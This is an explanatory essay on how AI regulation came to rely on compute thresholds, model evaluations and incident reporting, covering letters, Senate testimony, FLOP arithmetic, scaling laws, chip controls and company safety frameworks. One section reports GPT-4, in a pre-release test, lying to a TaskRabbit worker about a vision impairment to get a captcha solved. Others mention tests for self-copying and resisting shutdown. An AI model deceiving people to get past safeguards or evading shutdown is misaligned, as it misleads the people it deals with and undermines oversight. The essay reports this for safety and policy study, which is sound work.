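# How calls to regulate AI became compute thresholds, model evaluations and incident reporting, 2017 to 2026

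## What the early calls for regulation asked for, and what a law needs

Governments regulate advanced AI through laws, executive orders and official practices that try to prevent serious harm from the most capable models. By the end of 2026, much of this regulation relied on three tools. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A model evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, mostly dangerous ones such as helping someone make a weapon. Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority or the public when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In 2017, prominent people were already asking governments to act because AI might cause a catastrophe, but their requests were less specific than these tools.

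### The warnings of 2017

In July 2017, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the US National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some people but had never threatened society as a whole. Musk argued that governments usually create a regulator only after many bad things have happened, the public has protested and companies have resisted for years, which would be too slow for AI. He also argued that only a regulator could make all companies slow down together, because a company that held back would lose to one that did not.

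Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado then asked how leaders should approach something so large, and Musk advised them to learn as much as possible about the technology. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quoted his surprise at the idea of regulating "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He asked Musk what type of regulation there could be "beyond slow down". Musk proposed a standard regulatory agency that would first "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing and, once it understood the situation, write rules to protect the public.

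Musk did not name the companies the agency would watch or the information they would have to hand over. He said that companies should wait until regulators "are convinced that it's safe to proceed", but did not say what test would convince them. Without these details, no regulator could have checked compliance. Still, his advice to start by gathering information was reasonable, and the US executive order of 2023 began in much the same way, by requiring developers to report on their largest models. Musk also gave the governors a reason to be cautious about his request. He told them that regulations are "immortal" and recalled that some states once required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of every automobile.

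AI researchers disagreed about whether there was anything to regulate. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, told NPR that people who predict robot takeovers are projecting human traits onto machines, since the desire to dominate does not come with intelligence. Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, called Musk's warning alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Another respondent in the article opposed a new regulatory body and preferred research on "AI guardians", AI systems that check whether other AI systems obey the law.

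The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that researchers drew up at a conference in Asilomar, California, six months before Musk's speech. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, along with more than 2,300 others. Most of the principles address the people who build AI. The third comes closest to a request of governments, calling for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers.

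A few of the 23 Asilomar principles resemble later rules. Under principle 6, systems should be safe, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves, but the principles don't define "strict" or specify who would judge. Only principle 8 mentions an authority that could audit a system, and it concerns AI in court decisions. A company could have endorsed all 23 principles without changing its conduct, and an inspector would have had no grounds to object.

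### The requests of 2023

The next calls came after ChatGPT made language models famous. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It demanded that the pause be "public and verifiable" and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its request was far more definite than Musk's because it named an activity, a limit and a duration.

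The weak point of the proposed pause was its limit, and critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Power has no unit, and a laboratory cannot know for certain how capable a model will be until it has trained it. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated nine days after the letter, that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy for how powerful it is". A pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold. The institute did not propose a number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took.

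That April, the Future of Life Institute went further in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for lawmakers that contains early versions of all three tools. Independent auditors would test general-purpose models and those trained with large amounts of computation, partly to assess their potential use as weapons. Governments would require companies to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing power. National agencies would require records of AI safety incidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person because of a facial recognition error. A regulator could have enforced much of this if the brief had also specified how much computation counted as large, which tests to run, and how soon after an incident the record was due.

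The pause did not happen. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint" of one. On the same day the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the most cited computer scientists alive, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement asked governments to make the risk a priority but deliberately named no measure, so there was nothing to check. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the aim stated in its preamble was to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise. Its brevity probably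 helped so many rivals to sign, but it gave lawmakers no more to work from than the governors had in 2017.

Two weeks earlier, on 16 May 2023, one of those signatories, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, had given a Senate subcommittee a more detailed proposal. Senator John Kennedy had asked three witnesses what rules they would make (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the standards.

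Compliance with much of Altman's plan could be checked. A regulator can verify that a company holds a licence, and an auditor can repeat a test. However, the plan did not require companies to report accidents, and its first point relied on a capability scale that did not exist.

Christina Montgomery of IBM rejected this approach and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She saw no need for a new agency. Under her plan, companies would publish how their systems performed and assess their effects on the public. One advantage is that existing regulators already know their own fields. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so the use may be unknown when the developer releases the model. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, preferred a safety review like the one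 for new drugs, and an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them.

Altman later lost his enthusiasm for licensing. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

### What a law has to contain

Senator Jon Ossoff told Altman in 2023 that any law would need a section defining what it covers, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman replied that the easiest line would be the amount of compute that goes into a model, though he was not sure it was the best. He thought a line based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, would be harder to draw but more accurate. He wanted smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects to be exempt from the strictest rules.

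A law must first define whom it covers, so that companies can tell whether they have duties and courts can tell whether they broke them. Capability is the more natural basis for the definition because it is more closely tied to the danger, but the authorities would have to test every model to learn which ones they were entitled to test. Compute avoids this problem because a developer plans its training run in advance and so knows roughly how much computation it will use before the model exists. The Future of Life Institute's April brief added two practical reasons for using compute: it is easier to measure and monitor than talent, data or algorithms, and only a few companies supply the advanced chips.

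Compute cannot show that a model is dangerous, because two models trained with the same total may differ greatly in what they can do. Altman also warned that any threshold would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore treat compute as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

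The law must also give covered companies a duty that an outsider can check, such as running a stated test, keeping the results and acting on them in a stated way. A duty to "make your model safe" is too vague, because two honest inspectors could look at the same model and disagree. Model evaluations can provide the tests. To find out whether a model can copy itself onto another computer, for example, the developer can give it that task and record what happens, and an auditor can repeat the test. The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the test, and a model that fails at a dangerous task may later succeed with better instructions or tools.

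Authorities need a way to learn when something has gone wrong, because tests take place before or around release, and many failures appear only when large numbers of people use a system for purposes that nobody tested. Incident reports give that information to the people who write the rules and the tests. Asilomar's principle 7, on finding out why a system did harm, can be applied only if somebody has heard about the harm. Reports do not resolve Musk's complaint that regulators act too late, since a report follows the event. Requiring companies to report near misses as well would come closer to resolving it.

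### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, from which it learns. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Hence the six. (Some models use only a portion of their parameters on each token, and for those only that portion counts.)

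OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama has just over twice as many parameters as GPT-3 but took 120 times as much computation to train, mostly because it was trained on 52 times as much text. The two best-known legal thresholds are 10^25 operations, in the EU AI Act, and 10^26, in the 2023 US executive order. GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the lower threshold. Llama took nearly four times the lower threshold and would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation to reach the upper one.

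The same arithmetic gives a rough value for the pause letter's limit. The institute's April brief cited an estimate that GPT-4 took 7,000% more compute than GPT-3, or about 71 times as much. That comes to roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, between the two thresholds governments later chose.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at each of the two legal thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed the run would use Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a fast, low-precision number format. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so he counted only 40% of that speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour. He priced each chip-hour at $2. The table also applies Clark's assumptions to both models, and adds the time each run would take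 on 10,000 chips.

| | Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.11 million | 11 hours | $0.2 million |
| EU line | 10^25 | 3.5 million | 2 weeks | $6.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13.2 million | 8 weeks | $26 million |
| US line | 10^26 | 34.7 million | 21 weeks | $69 million |

These are the prices of one flawless run on rented chips, not what OpenAI or Meta paid. Clark multiplied them by 1.5 to allow for bugs and breakdowns, which raises the two figures to about $10 million and $104 million. Salaries, data and earlier experiments would add to that. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, Clark estimated that a flawless run of 10^26 operations would cost $119 million. Using a more precise number format on the H100 roughly halves the speed and so roughly doubles the price.

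A regulator can calculate training compute from the parameters and tokens in the developer's records, or from the chip-hours on a data centre's bills. The two totals should roughly agree.

A tenfold change in a compute threshold greatly changes which companies a law covers. When Clark wrote, probably very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted its law.

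## Researchers look for something governments could measure, 2018 to 2022

The case for regulating AI through computing power predates the pause letter. In March 2018, Tim Hwang (2018), a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that most writing on AI mentioned computing power only to say how much was now available. Hwang thought it could also give governments a point of control. Anyone can copy software and data, but chips come through a centralised supply chain that authorities can monitor, which makes rules about them harder to evade.

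Hwang listed the Asilomar principles among several efforts to shape the norms of the field. He expected such norms to become harder to enforce as more people gained access to the technology. Governments could already influence the supply of chips through export controls, trade policy and support for domestic industry. Hwang did not propose a threshold or duties for developers. He also warned that the opportunity to govern AI through chips might not last, because new methods might let models learn from a few examples, or reuse in one field what they had learned in another, and so need less computing power. Worries about access to chips could speed up research into such methods.

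### Counting the operations

Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated how much computation was used to train well-known AI systems. It found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in which chips double in power about every two years, the growth would have been sevenfold. Most of the difference came from researchers paying to use more chips at once.

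Amodei and Hernandez chose to measure the computation used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The later EU and US thresholds use the same quantity. They also called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with algorithms and data, an argument that the Future of Life Institute made to lawmakers five years later.

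They estimated it in the same two ways that a regulator could use, counting the operations where a research paper described the model fully and otherwise working from the chips and the training time. For the second method they usually assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. They show both for AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose victory in a 2012 contest set off the current wave of investment. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Training takes six operations for each step, as in the rule for language models:

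1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

The second method starts from the two graphics chips that ran for five and a half days:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 operations

The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 20 million times higher. The two methods do not always agree so closely. For a 2016-era system that searched for good network designs, the second gave a figure 41% above the first. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. That is enough to show a 300,000-fold trend, but not to enforce a law. An outsider's estimate of 5 × 10^24 operations would not show whether a model had passed 10^25, so a regulator needs the developer's own records.

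AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* objected that the data describe only the best-resourced projects and may imply little about progress if progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. This is a fair objection to using the trend as a forecast for the whole field, but it matters less to a government that wants to watch the few largest projects. The pace also did not hold. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used a larger set of systems and put the doubling time since 2010 at about six months.

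The OpenAI post also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training the paper's model took roughly 8 × 10^18 operations, so a regulator who looked only at large runs would have missed it.

### What a scaling law predicts

OpenAI's count showed how much compute developers used, but it did not measure what they got for it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared their loss. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When a developer divides its compute well between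 model size and data, the loss follows a simple curve:

loss ≈ (constant / compute)^0.05

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The curve fitted models across several orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the depth and width of a network made little difference when its total size stayed the same. A regulator could therefore learn something about a model from one number without studying its design.

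The curve summarises experimental results, and nobody has derived it from first principles. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the pattern is unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that different conditions can give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

One of their conclusions soon changed. They had advised that, with ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training tokens should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Three ways of fitting the data gave similar answers. The earlier team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs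 look worse than they needed to be.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute, about 6 × 10^23 operations, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

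For a lawmaker, this result suggests that compute is a better measure than parameters, but still an imperfect one. A measure based on parameters would have rated Gopher four times higher than Chinchilla, although Chinchilla was clearly more capable. A compute threshold would have treated the two alike. The best ratio, about 20 tokens for each parameter, minimises only the cost of training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run.

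A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over a large body of text, but not whether the model can plan a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. Text on such subjects contributes very little to the average, and abilities on particular tasks can appear suddenly as models grow. Some researchers attribute much of that suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36%. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. Sastry and colleagues report the counterargument that all-or-nothing success is often what matters in the real world, and that it has been hard to identify in advance a smoother measure that predicts it. Someone still has to test a model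 to find out whether it has a dangerous ability. Later, cheaper training and the arrival of reasoning models further weakened the link between compute and ability.

### Ways to check what a developer says

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examined how outsiders could check developers' claims. More than 80 AI organisations had published documents like the Asilomar principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own. The report observed that people trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions behind aviation safety, not because of manufacturers' publicity. It therefore asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough for evidence to count for or against them.

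"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", written by people from 30 organisations including OpenAI, Google and several universities, made ten recommendations. Four closely resembled later laws and practices: third-party auditing, red-teaming, incident sharing and compute measurement. The other six were rewards for outsiders who find flaws, records of how a system was built and used, research into how models reach their outputs, privacy tools, more secure chips, and public funding for computing power so that academics could test companies' claims.

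AI developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and personal data, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. Auditing was meant to solve this problem by letting an outsider examine the private material and tell the public only whether a claim was true. Brundage and colleagues considered several arrangements, from a body with government power to punish companies to private experts who would lose business if their reputations suffered. But in 2020 nobody had established methods for auditing AI or decided who would pay, so they recommended only that a task force study the options. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that an auditor could publish results in combined or anonymous form, and that competitors who shared information through an auditor would avoid some of the antitrust problems of sharing it directly.

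Red-teaming came from computer security, where a team imitates attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Few AI developers had people with the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to run red-teaming exercises and share their methods, and suggested a professional community across companies. They also warned that teams using the same methods might overlook the same flaws and create false confidence.

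Companies had little incentive to report incidents, because a company that reported its own failure would bear the embarrassment while its competitors and the public got most of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral body collect reports under confidentiality agreements, remove the companies' names and put the reports in a shared database. (The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, had already started one from public sources, the AI Incident Database.) They recommended that reporting be voluntary, but thought the experience could "inform any eventual government efforts to require or incentivize" it.

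In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted compute measured so that auditors could check what companies reported. They did not propose using it to decide which models were dangerous, a purpose it acquired later. Companies reported their compute in ways that outsiders could not compare, partly because chips work at several levels of numerical precision and partly because many projects build on models that someone else has already trained. Brundage and colleagues asked at least one laboratory to account for the compute used in a single project in great detail, but they expressly declined to call for comprehensive reporting by everyone. Detailed accounting would let an auditor notice, for example, that a company owned far more computing power than its reported projects had used, and ask how it used the rest.

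The report's authors conceded that narrow claims, such as a score on a particular safety test, are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about most, such as the claim that a system is safe. Having a way to check a claim also doesn't ensure that anyone will check it, or that a company will correct what an auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would have to require the evidence. That was sensible, but nearly all of their own recommendations relied on developers to act voluntarily, and several of the authors worked for those developers.

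### Governments as measurers

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should do much of the measuring themselves. Clark later estimated what it would cost to reach the two legal thresholds. The paper argued that governments tracked inflation and road traffic continuously but learned about AI mostly by calling in experts when something came up. If this continued, it warned, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, and a surprise would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

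Whittlestone and Clark took facial recognition testing as their model. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM improved its system in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continually, because companies keep updating their products. They also wanted national records of harm from AI and regular tracking of research progress.

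As one part of this plan, Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments monitor where developers were using large amounts of compute, as an early warning of who was likely to build highly capable systems. They cited Kaplan and colleagues for a direct relationship between a language model's compute and its potential for benefit and harm. But Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predicted text, so the link to harm was an inference. It was reasonable to use that inference to decide whom to watch, but it was too weak to show that a particular model was dangerous.

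A larger gap in the plan was that its early-warning system depended on developers continuing to publish how much computation they used. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should see only what an ordinary customer could see, and a customer can test a product but cannot see how much computation went into it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's figure in 2023. If developers do not disclose the figures voluntarily, a government has to require reports. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further than their plan and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

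These proposals came from a small group. Amodei worked on OpenAI's count and the scaling laws, Clark on the reports of 2020 and 2021, and Brundage, Avin, Sastry and Haydn Belfield on those of 2020 and 2024. The agreement among the proposals probably reflects how one group's thinking developed more than independent researchers reaching the same answer.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government set the first legal threshold in this history that depended on computing performance. It prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software needed to make advanced chips. The rule had little to do with safety testing. According to Sastry and colleagues, controls of this kind aim to slow a rival's technology, especially its military technology. The rule left out consumer products such as gaming chips, and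 the government updated it a year later.

A chip's performance is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer with chips half as fast can reach roughly the same total by using twice as many or running them for twice as long. The controls could make a large training run slower and more expensive for a Chinese company, but they did not limit the size of its models or require any developer to test or report anything. A ban on sales also left a possible loophole, because a customer abroad might rent computing power without owning a chip. Researchers soon proposed requiring cloud companies to identify such customers.

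Chip companies criticized the controls because they feared for their business with China, which retaliated with its own controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Other critics thought the policy would push China to develop its own industry, and pointed to an advanced Chinese-made chip in Huawei's phones. Defenders answered that China had sought independence in chipmaking long before 2022. The episode showed that a government could write a rule around the technical specifications of chips, though it remained in doubt whether a government could enforce one.

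### What is true of chips and what is true of a training run

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues combined these ideas, arguing that compute suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers produce it. They rated compute high on all four criteria and did not rate data, algorithms or human talent high on any of them. The ratings are their own judgements, for which they gave concrete reasons.

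Large collections of chips are detectable because they need so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can disconnect a user, and two users cannot have the same capacity at once. A published algorithm is much harder to control, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict an encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Few companies supply advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

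These arguments concern hardware, and only some of them carry over to a training run:

| Property | Chips | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, in large clusters | Partly: a data centre is visible from outside, but the work inside it is not |
| Excludable | Yes | Only through the chips, and only until the model exists and people can copy it |
| Quantifiable | Yes, by number and speed | Yes, by total operations, though without a full standard |
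| Few suppliers | Yes | No: anyone with enough chips can start one |

A legal compute threshold applies to the training run, so it relies directly on only one of the four properties, and the rest of its justification comes from the scaling laws. The other properties can still help with enforcement. On Clark's assumptions, 10,000 H100 chips need about 21 weeks to perform 10^26 operations. An inspector who knows what chips a company has, and how long it has had them, can therefore tell whether it could have crossed that threshold. The inspector needs records from the company or the data centre's owner to learn whether it did.

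Sastry and colleagues also argued that governments should act while models are being developed, whereas IBM's Montgomery had preferred to regulate harmful uses. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so authorities would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states could run stolen ones. This argument is strongest for models that could do great harm even if only one copy were running. It gives little reason to burden the training of ordinary models, and Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt small-scale computing altogether. They admitted that this exemption would miss specialised models that need little compute but could still be dangerous, for instance in military use. They expected better model tests to eventually allow more precise rules.

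## Testing models for dangerous abilities, from voluntary practice to expected duty

A government can use compute to decide which models to look at, but somebody then has to find out what those models can do. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, but it had no established test for those dangers. It first published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

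Between releases of GPT-2's different versions, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for evidence of harm. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text written by each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public, so holding back the full model would have done little to protect readers. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

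Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to attract attention, and others complained that academics could not study the model without access to it. By August, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A staged release could therefore delay access to such a model by months at most. OpenAI had also never said what result would make it withhold GPT-2 permanently.

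### An outside test of GPT-4

Four years later, a nonprofit called ARC Evals specialised in such tests. It was then a team at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley and is now an independent organisation called METR. It received early versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023 to investigate whether the model could survive and spread without human help. The researchers connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, with a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down.

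The researchers broke this down into smaller tasks, such as sending a deceptive email to a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring a human for a simple job. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the versions they tested were ineffective at the whole task, though they completed some of the smaller ones. In the best-known example, the model needed to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

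The reassuring part of the result had limits. The researchers could not train the model further on their tasks, which might have improved its performance, and they did not test the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. No law required OpenAI to invite them or act on their findings. Even so, the work gave regulators an example of a test they could ask for, with a stated threat, a set of tasks and a result that another team could try to reproduce.

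### Tests as a basis for rules

Two months after GPT-4's release, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed building such tests into every stage of a model's life. By extreme risks they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable political disruption. Developers would have to run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause such harm, for instance through cyberattacks, manipulation, help with weapons or copying itself onto other computers. They would also have to run alignment evaluations, which test whether the model is inclined to cause it, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

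Shevlane and colleagues suggested a cautious rule for combining the answers. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it misbehaved. To release it anyway, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. The rule makes sense because it is much easier to test what a model can do than how it is inclined to behave. Testers can see whether a model completes a cyberattack in a simulated network, but good behaviour in a hundred situations may not carry over to the next one.

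Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to examine smaller models for early signs of danger before training a large one, test the large model at intervals during training, and delay or pause the run if the results were bad enough. Developers would test again before release and after every significant update, and report worrying results to one another and to regulators. Shevlane and colleagues also called on policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable general-purpose models.

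Six weeks later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which shared seven authors with the earlier paper, set out a legal framework for such tests. It argued that ordinary product rules would not be enough for the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open publication.

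Anderljung and colleagues said regulation would need three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. They suggested that regulators could at first identify the relevant models by a very large amount of training compute, that developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities, and that companies might have to report serious accidents. An appendix gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold, the same figure that the US executive order used later that year. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

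Their most useful addition was a rule connecting the result of an assessment to what the developer may do next:

| Result of the assessment | What follows |
|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later improvements to the model | Release without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Release with close monitoring, keep the model's files from high-risk parties, and review after a period such as 12 months |
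| Severe risk in some uses, with other uses safe | Release with safeguards such as checks on customers' identity and bans on certain uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing than Altman had been in the Senate that May. They thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. Licensing might have been an excessive burden for the models of 2023. If it became justified, a government could license release, as it does for new drugs. It could also license development, because thieves may steal a model before release and a company may use it internally for months. The United States already certifies experimental aircraft before test flights and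 registers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

They acknowledged that regulation could entrench the largest companies and that a regulator with too little expertise could serve the industry's interests. The first concern applied to their own proposal, since the listed contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a new competitor. Being listed did not mean endorsing every claim, according to a note. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

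### Four rounds of promises

The companies made their first joint promise to governments at the White House on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to having their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models before release. The subjects tested would include biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. The commitments covered models more powerful overall than those already on the market. Critics of the pause letter had found nearly the same limit impossible to measure. The commitments also did not specify what a company had to do if a test went badly.

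Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, was the first safety framework from a major developer and was meant to fill this gap. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for both each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready for the level a model had reached.

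The company used compute only to decide when to test, and the test results to decide what to do next. ARC Evals published a general description of such policies the same month. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May.

Governments began to acquire their own testers in November 2023, when the UK held an international summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing models before release. The UK also announced an AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI (2025) dates its first evaluations to November 2023, and it studied more than 30 frontier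 systems over the next two years. It relied on companies to give it access voluntarily, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let it test models before release.

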